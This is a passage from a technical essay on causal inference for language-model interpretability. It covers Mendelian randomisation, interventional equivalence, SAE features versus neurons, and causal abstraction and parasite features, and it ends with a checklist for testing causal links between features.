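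Pleiotropy means that one variant affects several traits. The kind that threatens MR is horizontal pleiotropy, in which a variant affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the supposed cause. (If the variant affects $Y$ through $X$, that is the effect MR is meant to detect.) With one variant, no statistical test can distinguish a direct path from an effect of $X$, as the example with $X = 0.5Z + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = 0.2Z + \varepsilon_Y$ shows. Most responses to this problem therefore use several variants.

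If all the variants are valid, each should give the same ratio. Variants usually influence a trait through different biological routes, so their direct paths, if they have any, are unlikely to distort every ratio by the same amount. Disagreement between the ratios therefore suggests that some variants are invalid. The standard method, inverse-variance weighting, averages the ratios and gives more weight to the more precise ones. This is equivalent to plotting each variant's association with $Y$ against its association with $X$ and fitting a weighted line through the origin. The average is biased if the variants all have the same direct effect on $Y$, in both size and direction.

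MR-Egger fits the same line without forcing it through the origin. The slope then estimates the effect of $X$, and the intercept estimates the average direct effect. The table shows an example with three variants, a true effect of 0.4 and equally precise associations.

| | Association with X | Association with Y: no direct paths | Association with Y: direct paths of 0.1 each | Association with Y: direct paths of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 |
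|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Variant B | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Variant C | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Line through the origin: slope | | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MR-Egger: slope | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| MR-Egger: intercept | | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

When every variant has the same direct effect, MR-Egger, unlike the standard method, recovers the true effect. In the last column, the direct effects are proportional to the variants' effects on $X$. All three ratios are 0.6 and the intercept is zero, so the error can't be detected from the data. MR-Egger therefore needs the direct effects to be independent of the instruments' strength, which is known as the InSIDE assumption. Xue and Pan point out that this assumption fails in an important case, when the variants act on a hidden common cause of $X$ and $Y$. A variant with a larger effect on that common cause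 then has both a larger effect on $X$ and a larger effect on $Y$ that bypasses $X$.

The weighted median method sorts the ratios, weights them by precision and takes the middle one. If five equally precise variants give ratios of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 while the average is 0.54. The method works with direct paths of any size and pattern, provided that valid variants carry more than half of the total weight, which researchers cannot confirm directly.

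Xue and Pan tested several of these approaches on LDL cholesterol and coronary artery disease, because trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs have established that LDL causes the disease. Their data came from genetic studies with up to 295,826 people for LDL and 336,860 for the disease, and they used 22 variants associated with both. Applied to one variant at a time, MR Steiger gave the right direction for 16, no clear answer for five, and the wrong direction, from the disease to LDL, for one. Combining all 22 on the assumption that none had a direct path did not settle the direction. A version that allowed for direct paths, as MR-Egger does, gave the right direction.

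Two-way MR did not establish the direction in the same comparison, even with the MR-Egger or weighted median estimator. This fits Xue and Pan's earlier warning about choosing instruments by statistical association. A variant that raises LDL is also associated with heart disease, so it can be chosen as an instrument for heart disease. An estimator that tolerates a minority of bad instruments does not help when most of the instruments are for the wrong variable.

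These methods are easy to run, and many of the resulting studies appear to be poor. In a *European Journal of Epidemiology* editorial, *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) count about 16,000 papers that mention MR in their title or abstract. They looked through the hundred or so most recent and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality. Many tested for links between variables with little reason to expect one, did not discuss whether the genetic change resembles any realistic intervention, or contained clear methodological errors.

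Free software linked to public genetic databases can now run a basic analysis in minutes. Annual users of one such platform rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Searches per user also rose steeply, which suggests that some users try many pairs of traits and publish the ones that come out significant. Paper mills, companies that sell ready-made research papers, use the same tools. In response, the journal sends MR papers out for review only if the authors have completed a reporting checklist, which asks them to discuss gene–environment equivalence.

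*The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* reports that papers using MR to estimate curved relationships appeared in leading journals and influenced clinical guidelines, then were retracted after other researchers found serious flaws in the methods. Software can compute a ratio for any variant and any two traits, but it cannot establish that the variant affects the outcome only through the supposed cause.

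## What experiments settle in a larger graph

Mendelian randomisation usually concerns one supposed cause and one outcome. Someone studying a language model may have dozens of features and want to know which ones directly affect which others. Each experiment on a feature can rule out some of the causal graphs that fit the observed data. The graphs that remain indistinguishable after a given set of experiments form an interventional equivalence class.

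### Experiments as extra nodes

Yang and colleagues add one node to the causal graph for each experiment, with an arrow to every variable that the experiment changes. If the graph is the chain $1 \to 2 \to 3$ and $E_2$ is an experiment on variable 2, the augmented graph is the chain plus the arrow $E_2 \to 2$.

Researchers can use separation in the augmented graph to predict what an experiment should leave unchanged. The only path from $E_2$ to variable 1 runs through a collider at 2, so variable 1 has the same distribution with and without the experiment. The distribution of variable 3 changes, but variable 2 blocks the path from $E_2$ to 3, so the distribution of 3 for any given value of 2 stays the same. Comparing experimental data with ordinary data tests both predictions.

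An experiment node does the same job in the graph as an instrument. It has no incoming arrows because the experimenter decides when to intervene, so it satisfies independence. Its only arrow leads to the target, so it satisfies exclusion. It satisfies relevance if the intervention changes the target's behaviour. An experiment with two targets has two arrows, like a pleiotropic gene variant, and cannot orient a link between those targets. For the same reason, MRPC leaves the link between two traits undirected when one variant affects both.

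One technical difference is that Yang and colleagues treat experiment nodes as settings, not as random variables. If researchers run one experiment at a time, $E_3$ must be off whenever $E_2$ is on. If the nodes were treated as random variables, $E_2$ and $E_3$ would therefore depend on each other in a way that the graph doesn't imply, which would violate faithfulness.

### Which arrows an experiment orients

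Yang and colleagues prove that, given observational data alongside the experiments, two graphs are indistinguishable if and only if their augmented graphs have the same adjacencies and the same colliders with unlinked parents. This is Verma and Pearl's criterion applied to the augmented graphs.

By the theorem, an experiment on a target $t$ orients every link between $t$ and a neighbour $k$ that the experiment does not change. If $k$ drives $t$, the augmented graph contains the collider $E_t \to t \leftarrow k$. If $t$ drives $k$, it does not, so the two directions belong to different classes. Gamella, Taeb and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* that the Meek rules may then orient further links. These rules orient a link when the other direction would create a loop or a collider that the data have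 already excluded.

For example, the Markov equivalence class of the chain $1 \to 2 \to 3$ has three members. The table lists which other variables respond to an experiment under each member.

| Graph | Experiment on 1 | Experiment on 2 | Experiment on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 and 3 respond | 3 responds | neither responds |
| 1 ← 2 → 3 | neither responds | 1 and 3 respond | neither responds |
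| 1 ← 2 ← 3 | neither responds | 1 responds | 1 and 2 respond |

Suppose the first row is the true graph. An experiment on variable 1 orients $1 \to 2$. The other link must then be $2 \to 3$, because $3 \to 2$ would make 2 a collider, which the observational data have already ruled out. An experiment on variable 2 orients both links directly. An experiment on variable 3 orients only $2 \to 3$ and leaves the direction between 1 and 2 unknown.

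The value of an experiment also depends on which graph is true. If variable 2 drives both of the others, an experiment on 1 no longer identifies the graph, because the second and third rows predict the same result. Only an experiment on 2 identifies the true graph in all three cases.

Larger graphs can need many experiments. In the earlier example of ten features, all adjacent to one another, there are $10!$ possible causal orders. An experiment on one feature shows which of the other nine come before it and which come after. This leaves $4! \times 5! = 2{,}880$ possible orders if the target is fifth in the true order, and $9! = 362{,}880$ if it is first. Even with the luckiest choice of targets, orienting every link takes five single-feature experiments, because each pair of neighbours in the order must include at least one target.

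Changing several features at once reduces the number of experiments needed. If each of the ten features has a different four-digit binary code, and experiment $k$ changes all features whose $k$-th digit is 1, four experiments are enough. Any two features differ in at least one digit, so some experiment changes exactly one of them and orients the link between them. These counts assume there are no hidden common causes and the statistical tests make no errors.

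### Hard and soft interventions without hidden causes

Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann characterised these classes for hard interventions in 2012. For each experiment, their criterion removes all arrows into the targets. Two graphs are indistinguishable if their trimmed versions are Markov equivalent for every experiment. In *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013), they set each target to a random value drawn independently of everything else. The nearest equivalent in a language model is an interchange intervention with a randomly chosen donor prompt.

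Hauser and Bühlmann conjectured that soft interventions would yield the same classes, and Yang and colleagues proved it when observational data are available. So if there are no hidden common causes, steering a feature orients the same arrows as replacing its value. Detecting the effect of a weak change may still take more data.

### Why the experiments need ordinary data as well

Yang and colleagues give a two-variable example of why observational data can be necessary. If researchers intervene softly on $X$ in one experiment and on $Y$ in another, but never record the system undisturbed, they cannot distinguish $X \to Y$ from $Y \to X$.

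For example, let $X$ have variance 1 and let $Y = 0.6X + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.64. Each experiment adds an independent random variable with variance 1 to its target.

| | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on X | 2 | 1.36 | 1.2 |
| Experiment on Y | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| No experiment | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first two rows alone can be explained by $Y \to X$. Under this explanation, the experiment on $X$ does not affect $Y$, so the undisturbed variance of $Y$ must be 1.36. The experiment on $Y$ does not change how $X$ depends on $Y$, so without any experiment $X = 0.3Y$ plus noise of variance 0.82. Each experiment is assumed to have changed its own target in whatever way the data require. This explanation fits both rows exactly, but the third row rules it out because the undisturbed variance of $Y$ is 1, not 1.36.

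The general reason is that comparing the two experiments is like comparing a baseline with an experiment that changes both variables at once, which cannot orient the link between them. Hard interventions avoid this problem here. If the experimenter sets $X$ independently of everything else and $Y$ still correlates with it, $X$ must drive $Y$, even without a baseline. For soft interventions inside a language model, researchers can easily get a baseline by running the same prompts again without the edit.

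These results all assume that researchers know which variables an experiment changes. Gamella and colleagues study linear Gaussian models with unknown intervention targets and show that an intervention that only shifts averages leaves the equivalence class as large as before. Suppose someone adds 2 to $X$ in the example, which raises the average of $Y$ by 1.2. The reverse model $X = 0.6Y + \varepsilon$ fits equally well if the intervention directly raised $Y$ by 1.2 and $X$ by 1.28, because the rise in $Y$ adds the other 0.72 to $X$.

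Changes in variance are more informative than shifts in averages. When the amount added to $X$ varies at random with variance 1, the slope of $X$ on $Y$ rises from 0.6 to 0.88, and a reverse model with a fixed coefficient cannot reproduce both values. Steering every prompt by the same constant shifts only the average, so anyone who doubts that an edit reaches only the intended feature has a reason to vary the amount.

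### When hidden common causes are possible

Hidden common causes change the comparison between hard and soft interventions. *Distributional Invariances and Interventional Markov Equivalence for Mixed Graph Models* (Solus, 2019) extends the augmented graph to systems with such causes, but only if no variable both influences another and shares a hidden cause with it. This condition excludes the case where instruments are most useful. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) allows that case.

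Their opening example has the structure of Mendelian randomisation. The first graph is $Z \to X \to Y$ with a hidden variable that influences both $X$ and $Y$, so $Z$ is a valid instrument. The second graph adds a direct arrow $Z \to Y$, which violates exclusion. $Z$ and $Y$ are dependent in both graphs, even after adjusting for the collider $X$. A soft intervention on $X$ leaves all the connections in place, so tests of independence and invariance still cannot distinguish the graphs.

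A hard intervention on $X$ cuts it off from $Z$ and from the hidden variable, so any remaining dependence between $Z$ and $Y$ must come from the direct arrow. Epidemiologists cannot run this test, but in the numerical example from Mendelian randomisation, holding $X$ fixed would reduce the covariance of $Z$ and $Y$ from 0.2 to 0 if exclusion holds, and from 0.3 to 0.1 if there is a direct path of 0.1.

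Soft interventions can be enough even here under stronger assumptions. If all effects are linear, researchers can use the ratio estimate to get $X$'s effect on $Y$ from a random shift in $X$, then find the direct path by subtracting the part of the covariance that runs through $X$. Zhou and colleagues' comparison does not assume any particular shape for the effects.

To compare the two kinds of intervention more generally, they listed every possible graph over a few variables, including all placements of hidden common causes between pairs. They then drew 30 random graphs of each size and counted how many of the listed graphs were still consistent with data from two conditions, each either an intervention on one variable or no intervention.

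| Variables | Possible graphs | Average left after hard interventions | Average left after soft interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 200 | 19.5 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 34,752 | 677 | 1,219 |

The averages for four variables are imprecise, with standard errors of 228 and 362. In a larger sampling exercise with five variables, all linked to one another, the gap between hard and soft interventions widened as more pairs shared a hidden cause. Hard interventions left about 80% as many candidates as soft ones when 10% of pairs shared a hidden cause, and about 37% as many when 90% did.

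But soft interventions sometimes reveal more than hard ones. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four variables, $X_1$, $X_2$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, where the only connections are hidden common causes, each shared by one $X$ and one $Y$. One experiment intervenes on both $X$s and the other on both $Y$s, with no observational data. Hard interventions cut every connection, so all four variables look independent in both experiments, and the data fit all 16 possible patterns of hidden causes. Soft interventions leave the connections in place, so the data show which pairs share a hidden cause.

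Observational data would solve the problem in that example, since they show the connections before any intervention cuts them. Zhou and colleagues also present two graphs that soft interventions can distinguish but hard ones cannot, even when combined with observational data. The experiments intervene on $Y$ alone and on $X$ and $Y$ together.

For example, suppose either $X$ drives $Y$ or a hidden variable drives both. A hard intervention on $Y$ removes the dependence between them in either case, and intervening on $X$ as well does not help distinguish the two cases. Under a soft intervention, $Y$ still responds to its causes. If one experiment intervenes softly on $Y$ and another applies the same intervention while also changing $X$, the change to $X$ alters $Y$ only if $X$ drives it. An additional experiment with a hard intervention on $X$ alone would also distinguish the two cases.

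Zhou and colleagues suggest that mixing hard and soft interventions may be more efficient than using either kind alone. Both are easy to apply to features. Replacing a feature's value (a hard intervention) tests whether a connection remains when the feature's normal causes no longer affect it, while steering (a soft one) lets those causes keep affecting it.

### Learning a graph from images

The theory assumes perfect knowledge of the probability distributions, but features are noisy readings by a learned network. In the closest experimental test, *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a program could recover a causal graph using only images of the variables.

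Ding and colleagues simulated a scene in which a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp form a chain of seven variables. Equations generated the state of each object, and a renderer drew the scene as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained a neural network to estimate the seven states from images labelled with the true states. They then corrected its estimates using 896 images from interventions whose exact values they knew, and froze the network and the correction.

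A standard graph-learning algorithm, run on 6,000 ordinary images, found all six links correctly but none of their directions. Theory predicts this, because a chain of seven variables has no colliders and its equivalence class contains seven graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point.

The main comparison added as many as 3,600 images, in batches of 1,800. In one arm, every image in a batch came from hard interventions that set one chosen variable to various values. The other arm received the same number of new images without interventions. Both arms used the same frozen network and the same correction, so only the source of the extra images differed. Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison with three separately trained networks.

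The program orients a link between two variables by computing the correlation between their readings twice, first when the experimenter sets the first variable and then when the experimenter sets the second. If the correlation is above 0.15 in the first case, below 0.15 in the second, and the two differ by at least 0.05, the arrow runs from the first variable to the second. This is the logic of two-way Mendelian randomisation. The program then applies the Meek rules to the remaining links.

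The interventions recovered the exact graph in all three runs. With additional ordinary images instead, all six links stayed undirected in every run. When the program rotated through the targets in a fixed order, one batch of interventions was enough in each run. This fits the theory, in which one well-placed experiment can orient a whole chain. Choosing the variable with the most undirected links took two batches in two of the three runs.

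The result partly depends on how the program treats missing evidence. If only one of two linked variables has been experimented on, the program takes a weak correlation as evidence that the arrow points toward that variable. This is valid only because the simulation contains no hidden common causes. In a separate check with the same three networks, Ding and colleagues required evidence from both sides of a link, and all six links in one run stayed undirected.

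The fixed threshold was also unreliable. In two repetitions with newly sampled images, the strategy that targets undirected links failed to recover the full graph for one of the three networks. Both times, the correlation in the wrong direction was about 0.153, just above the cut-off of 0.15, so the program kept sampling until its budget ran out. In a different set of eight runs, observation alone never recovered the full graph, and the same kind of threshold recovered it in four. A rule based on confidence intervals, which Ding and colleagues had tuned on other runs, recovered it in all eight.

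Ding and colleagues also tested their full system on eight tasks, including other simulated scenes. It recovered the exact graph in two tasks and made four to nine errors in each of the other six. Even with interventions, a program can misread the variables, miss a link or include a false one.

In the domino experiment, Ding and colleagues also knew what the seven variables were, which researchers seldom know inside a language model. The training labels tied each reading to one object. In the simulation, an intervention on a domino changed that domino and affected other objects only through it. SAE features come without such labels, and a direction that appears to represent one concept may combine several.

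## Deciding what counts as one feature

A test of direction needs two well-defined variables, and in a language model the researcher has to define both. If a variable is poorly defined, the causal question is ambiguous. For example, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that "does obesity cause death?" has no answer until we specify how body weight would change. Dieting, exercise, surgery and smoking can all lower weight, but they affect survival differently, so each defines a different causal question.

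"Does the Paris feature drive the France feature?" is incomplete in the same way. Let $A$ be the value of one SAE feature at layer 10, on the last token of a city's name, and let $B$ be the value of another at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt. One complete question is how much $B$ changes on average, over a stated set of prompts $p$, when an experimenter adds $c$ times $A$'s direction $d_A$ to the layer-10 activations $a$:

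$$\tau(c) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[B(p;\ a + c\,d_A) - B(p;\ a)\big].$$

Replacing $A$'s value with one from a donor prompt is a different question and may have a different answer.

### What to fix in advance

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should specify its estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as $\tau(c)$. The intervention class is the set of edits the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could imply more than the method establishes. A typical example is claiming that a model "encodes" a concept based on activation patching alone.

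Whether an arrow exists can depend on which edits are permitted. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe two small circuits for the same task. The task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols are alike, meaning that the symbols match within both pairs or within neither. The first circuit computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second does ($B_2$), then compares the two results. The second also computes whether the first pair matches ($D_1$), but a separate variable $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and the output copies $D_2$.

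$B_1$ and $D_1$ have the same value on every input, but only changing $B_1$ changes the output. A researcher could describe the second circuit in the first one's variables, since $B_2$ is true exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. "Setting $B_1$" in the second circuit would then mean rewriting how $D_2$ depends on the symbols. Whether $B_1$ affects the output there depends on whether that rewrite counts as a permitted intervention.

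The equivalence class matters because training a feature dictionary does not fully determine its features. Let $r$ be an encoder and $q$ a decoder, trained only to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x - q(r(x))\rVert^2$. For any invertible function $g$, the encoder $g^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $q\circ g$ have the same error, because $g$ and its inverse cancel. If one coordinate tracks speech and another tracks music, another solution with the same error can blend speech and music in both. An SAE's penalty on total activity excludes many such blends, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

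Some tasks are possible despite this ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require knowing which group of dimensions holds a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. A test of causal direction requires at least that the two features are not mixed with each other. If $A+B$ and $A-B$ would serve as well as $A$ and $B$, there is no definite pair of features whose causal direction could be tested.

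Better data can reduce the ambiguity. Joshi and others developed sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under certain assumptions, the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

### Whether a formalism can validate the variables

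Others draw a more sceptical lesson from Hernán: variables must be defined before causal inference begins, and nothing in the formalism can validate the definitions. Researchers can use a causal graph to compare only hypotheses stated in its variables, so a poor choice of variables can exclude the right hypothesis before anyone collects data. Algorithms that find features without labels still depend on human choices, because people pick the training data, the penalty and the dictionary size, and judge those choices by whether the features look right on familiar examples.

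Past failures in interpretability support this view. Researchers had used one kind of edit to locate facts in particular layers of a model, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that those locations did not predict which layers were best for changing the facts. The sceptics recommend defining each variable in ordinary language, having a language model score texts against the definition, and having people check a sample of perhaps a hundred scores. They think publishing the labelling procedure is more important than publishing the code.

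Joshi and colleagues concede that human supervision always enters, through the data a method relies on and through the later interpretation. But they reply that a theorem lets researchers know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. For example, when sentiment and topic always change together, the theory predicts that the feature will combine them, and the remedy is to use texts in which they vary separately. Reading a hundred of the original texts might not expose the problem, because in those texts a feature for both looks the same as a feature for either. The sceptics can answer that somebody still has to read the new texts to decide whether they differ in sentiment alone.

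The dispute affects how a researcher describes the result of a direction test more than the result itself. Once the researcher has defined $A$ and $B$ as calculations on activations, whether adding to $A$ changes $B$ doesn't depend on what they are called. Reporting that the concept of Paris drives the concept of France, however, requires human judgement.

### Neurons, dictionary features and trained directions

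The calculation can start from a single neuron, an SAE feature or a direction trained to match a concept. Several studies from 2026 have strengthened the case for neurons, which had long seemed the worst option because of superposition. In these studies, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Each layer usually has one MLP block, which computes thousands of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function, and mixes the results into an output vector. The block adds that vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

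In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that let Llama 3.1 8B choose correctly between singular and plural verbs. They replaced all the other units with their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as the neurons, which required about 100 times as many units as using the hidden neurons. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 hidden neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, which is close to the number of SAE features needed. Arora and colleagues suggest that fewer hidden neurons are needed because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, while nothing comparable happens to the entries of the output vector.

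In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

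*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons made it possible to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, some neurons had several unrelated functions.

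Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not settle what variable a neuron represents, because a neuron with one effect can have unrelated triggers. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. If this neuron is the supposed cause in a test, its single effect makes it a good variable. But if it is the supposed outcome, another feature might influence it only on prompts about passwords, and an effect averaged over both kinds of prompt would not be accurate for either kind.

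Despite the good results for single neurons, a model's computation can involve many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

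A neuron's main advantage for a test of direction is that the network itself computes its value, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network whose training might have turned out differently. But a single neuron's effect may be too small to detect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An SAE feature can capture a pattern across many neurons without labelled examples. A trained direction can target a chosen concept, but needs labelled examples.

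The best unit may also differ between the cause and the outcome, because a researcher has to edit the cause but only measure the outcome. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model about as well as trained methods. On that evidence, a trained direction is often the better choice for measuring the outcome, while a neuron can be good enough for editing the cause.

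### Split, merged and duplicated features

A larger SAE dictionary often splits a concept into several narrower features. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for French cities, for example, might stay at zero on "Paris" while a separate Paris feature activates. Neurons also become more specific in larger networks. Cammarata trained versions of one image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a large version had separate neurons for specific cars.

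Splitting and merging can both hide a real effect. Suppose concept $P$ raises $B$ by 0.4 per unit and concept $R$ lowers it by 0.4. If a merged feature's direction changes $P$ and $R$ equally, steering it has no effect on $B$. Total cholesterol has a similar problem because it adds LDL and HDL together. Suppose instead that a larger dictionary splits $P$ into ten features, each active on a different tenth of the relevant prompts. Removing $P$ would lower $B$ by 0.4 on average, but removing one of the ten features would lower it by only 0.04, which a small experiment could easily miss.

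Two features can also be readings of a single quantity. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different datasets can find different directions, each capturing part of the concept. In the extreme case, $A = 2Q$ and $B = 3Q$ for some quantity $Q$ at one layer. Any edit that raises $Q$ by 1 raises $A$ by 2 and $B$ by 3. Every edit to $A$ is therefore also an edit to $B$, so edits cannot distinguish "$A$ drives $B$" from "$B$ drives $A$". Asking for the direction is like asking whether the temperature in Celsius causes the temperature in Fahrenheit. If $A$ and $B$ instead had a hidden common cause, an experimenter could change $A$ alone and see that $B$ stays the same.

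Duplicates are harder to recognise when each reading combines a shared quantity $Q$ with something of its own, as in $A = Q + S$ and $B = Q + T$. The correlation is high but imperfect, so the two look like separate variables. An edit along $A$'s direction will usually change $Q$ as well, so $B$ appears to respond, and an edit along $B$'s direction makes $A$ appear to respond. Two-way Mendelian randomisation would suggest that each drives the other. If the researcher reads $B$ at a later layer than $A$, only the edit to $A$ affects the other reading. The result looks like a clear causal arrow from $A$ to $B$, though the network may only have carried $Q$ forward.

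### Causal abstraction as a standard

Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for a task, with named intermediate variables, and matches each variable to part of the network. The match is good if intervening on the network and intervening on the algorithm always have corresponding results:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

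Here $L_i$ is the network after an edit $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and $\tau$ (now a function, not the average effect above) maps states of the network to states of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not specify where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction does so by assigning each variable its own group of units.

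Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example for the two-pair task, using a network with hand-chosen weights. Two of its hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$. Together they represent whether the first pair matches. Copying both values from an input whose first pair matches into a run on another input makes the network behave as if that input's first pair matched.

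In a network trained on this task, the researchers found no groups of individual units that worked, but they did find groups of coordinates that worked after rotating the layer's activations. The usual method for finding such rotations is distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps the values of chosen coordinates between pairs of prompts and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's. DAS is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on test prompts that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

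Allowing more than rotations makes the standard much weaker. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the transformation, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always have different activations, at every layer;
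- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted transformation can act as a lookup table. Since activations identify the prompt exactly, the transformation can encode the prompts involved in a swap, the algorithm's answer, and the activation that makes the network give that answer. The match then reflects the transformation and is almost no evidence of how the network works.

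Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem on Pythia language models with random weights. The task was to read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and name the recipient. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. A trained nonlinear transformation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although the untrained models cannot do the task. With rotations, accuracy rose over the model's training much as its task performance did. The nonlinear transformation failed when the test sentences used names absent from its own training data.

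A match is somewhat more informative if the transformation is restricted. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the size of its linear maps so that they cannot amplify a faint signal. These limits rest on assumptions about how networks store information, so the sceptics about formalism have a point. Testing the match on new names or new sentence types requires weaker assumptions and would have exposed the lookup table.

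### Features that the network does not use

Even a linear map can find a feature that the network does not ordinarily use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map in Pythia 1B that makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model should not follow one.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents the subject's gender as $g$, which is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and its grammatical number as $n$. The model chooses a singular verb when $n$ is negative and a plural verb when $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so both have $n = -1$. Now define a feature $z = g + n$, and suppose we edit it by changing only $n$. "The man" has $z = -2$ and "the woman" has $z = 0$. Giving the first sentence the second one's value of $z$ therefore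 raises $n$ from −1 to +1, and the model continues "the man" with "are". The two sentences differ in $z$ only because of gender, but the edit changes the verb through number, even though gender never influences the verb in normal operation.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and suspect that SAEs can produce them too. An SAE's structure allows this, because it reads a feature with its encoder weights and edits it along a separate decoder direction.

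Sutter and colleagues' second case is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B might have an internal variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. They found a feature that behaved like this variable. Replacing the feature's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked.

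Two diagnostics suggested that the feature was a parasite. First, the team removed the two dimensions that the feature used. The model's accuracy at addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both normally and when the team removed two random dimensions instead. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not rely on the feature's dimensions, since networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

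Second, they moved prompts to many points in those two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. With a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. With the parasites, both groups lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

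### Checks before testing an edge

These problems suggest several checks to make before testing whether $A$ drives $B$.

1. Write down the layer, token position, direction or neuron, sign, prompts and planned edit for both variables before looking at any effects. In a dictionary with thousands of features, some pairs will appear connected by chance.
2. Compare each feature's description with its behaviour on new text, including text where it should be inactive. Weak activations deserve a separate look, since they often cover a broader topic than strong ones.
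3. Find prompts where $A$ is high and $B$ is low, and prompts where the reverse is true. If there are none, $A$ and $B$ may be one variable.
4. Train a second dictionary with a different random start and another of a different size, and look for counterparts of both features. If a concept has split, edit its parts together.
5. Check that the model uses $A$ in normal operation, by removing it and by comparing prompts on which it is naturally high and low. An effect that appears only under artificial edits may come from a parasite.
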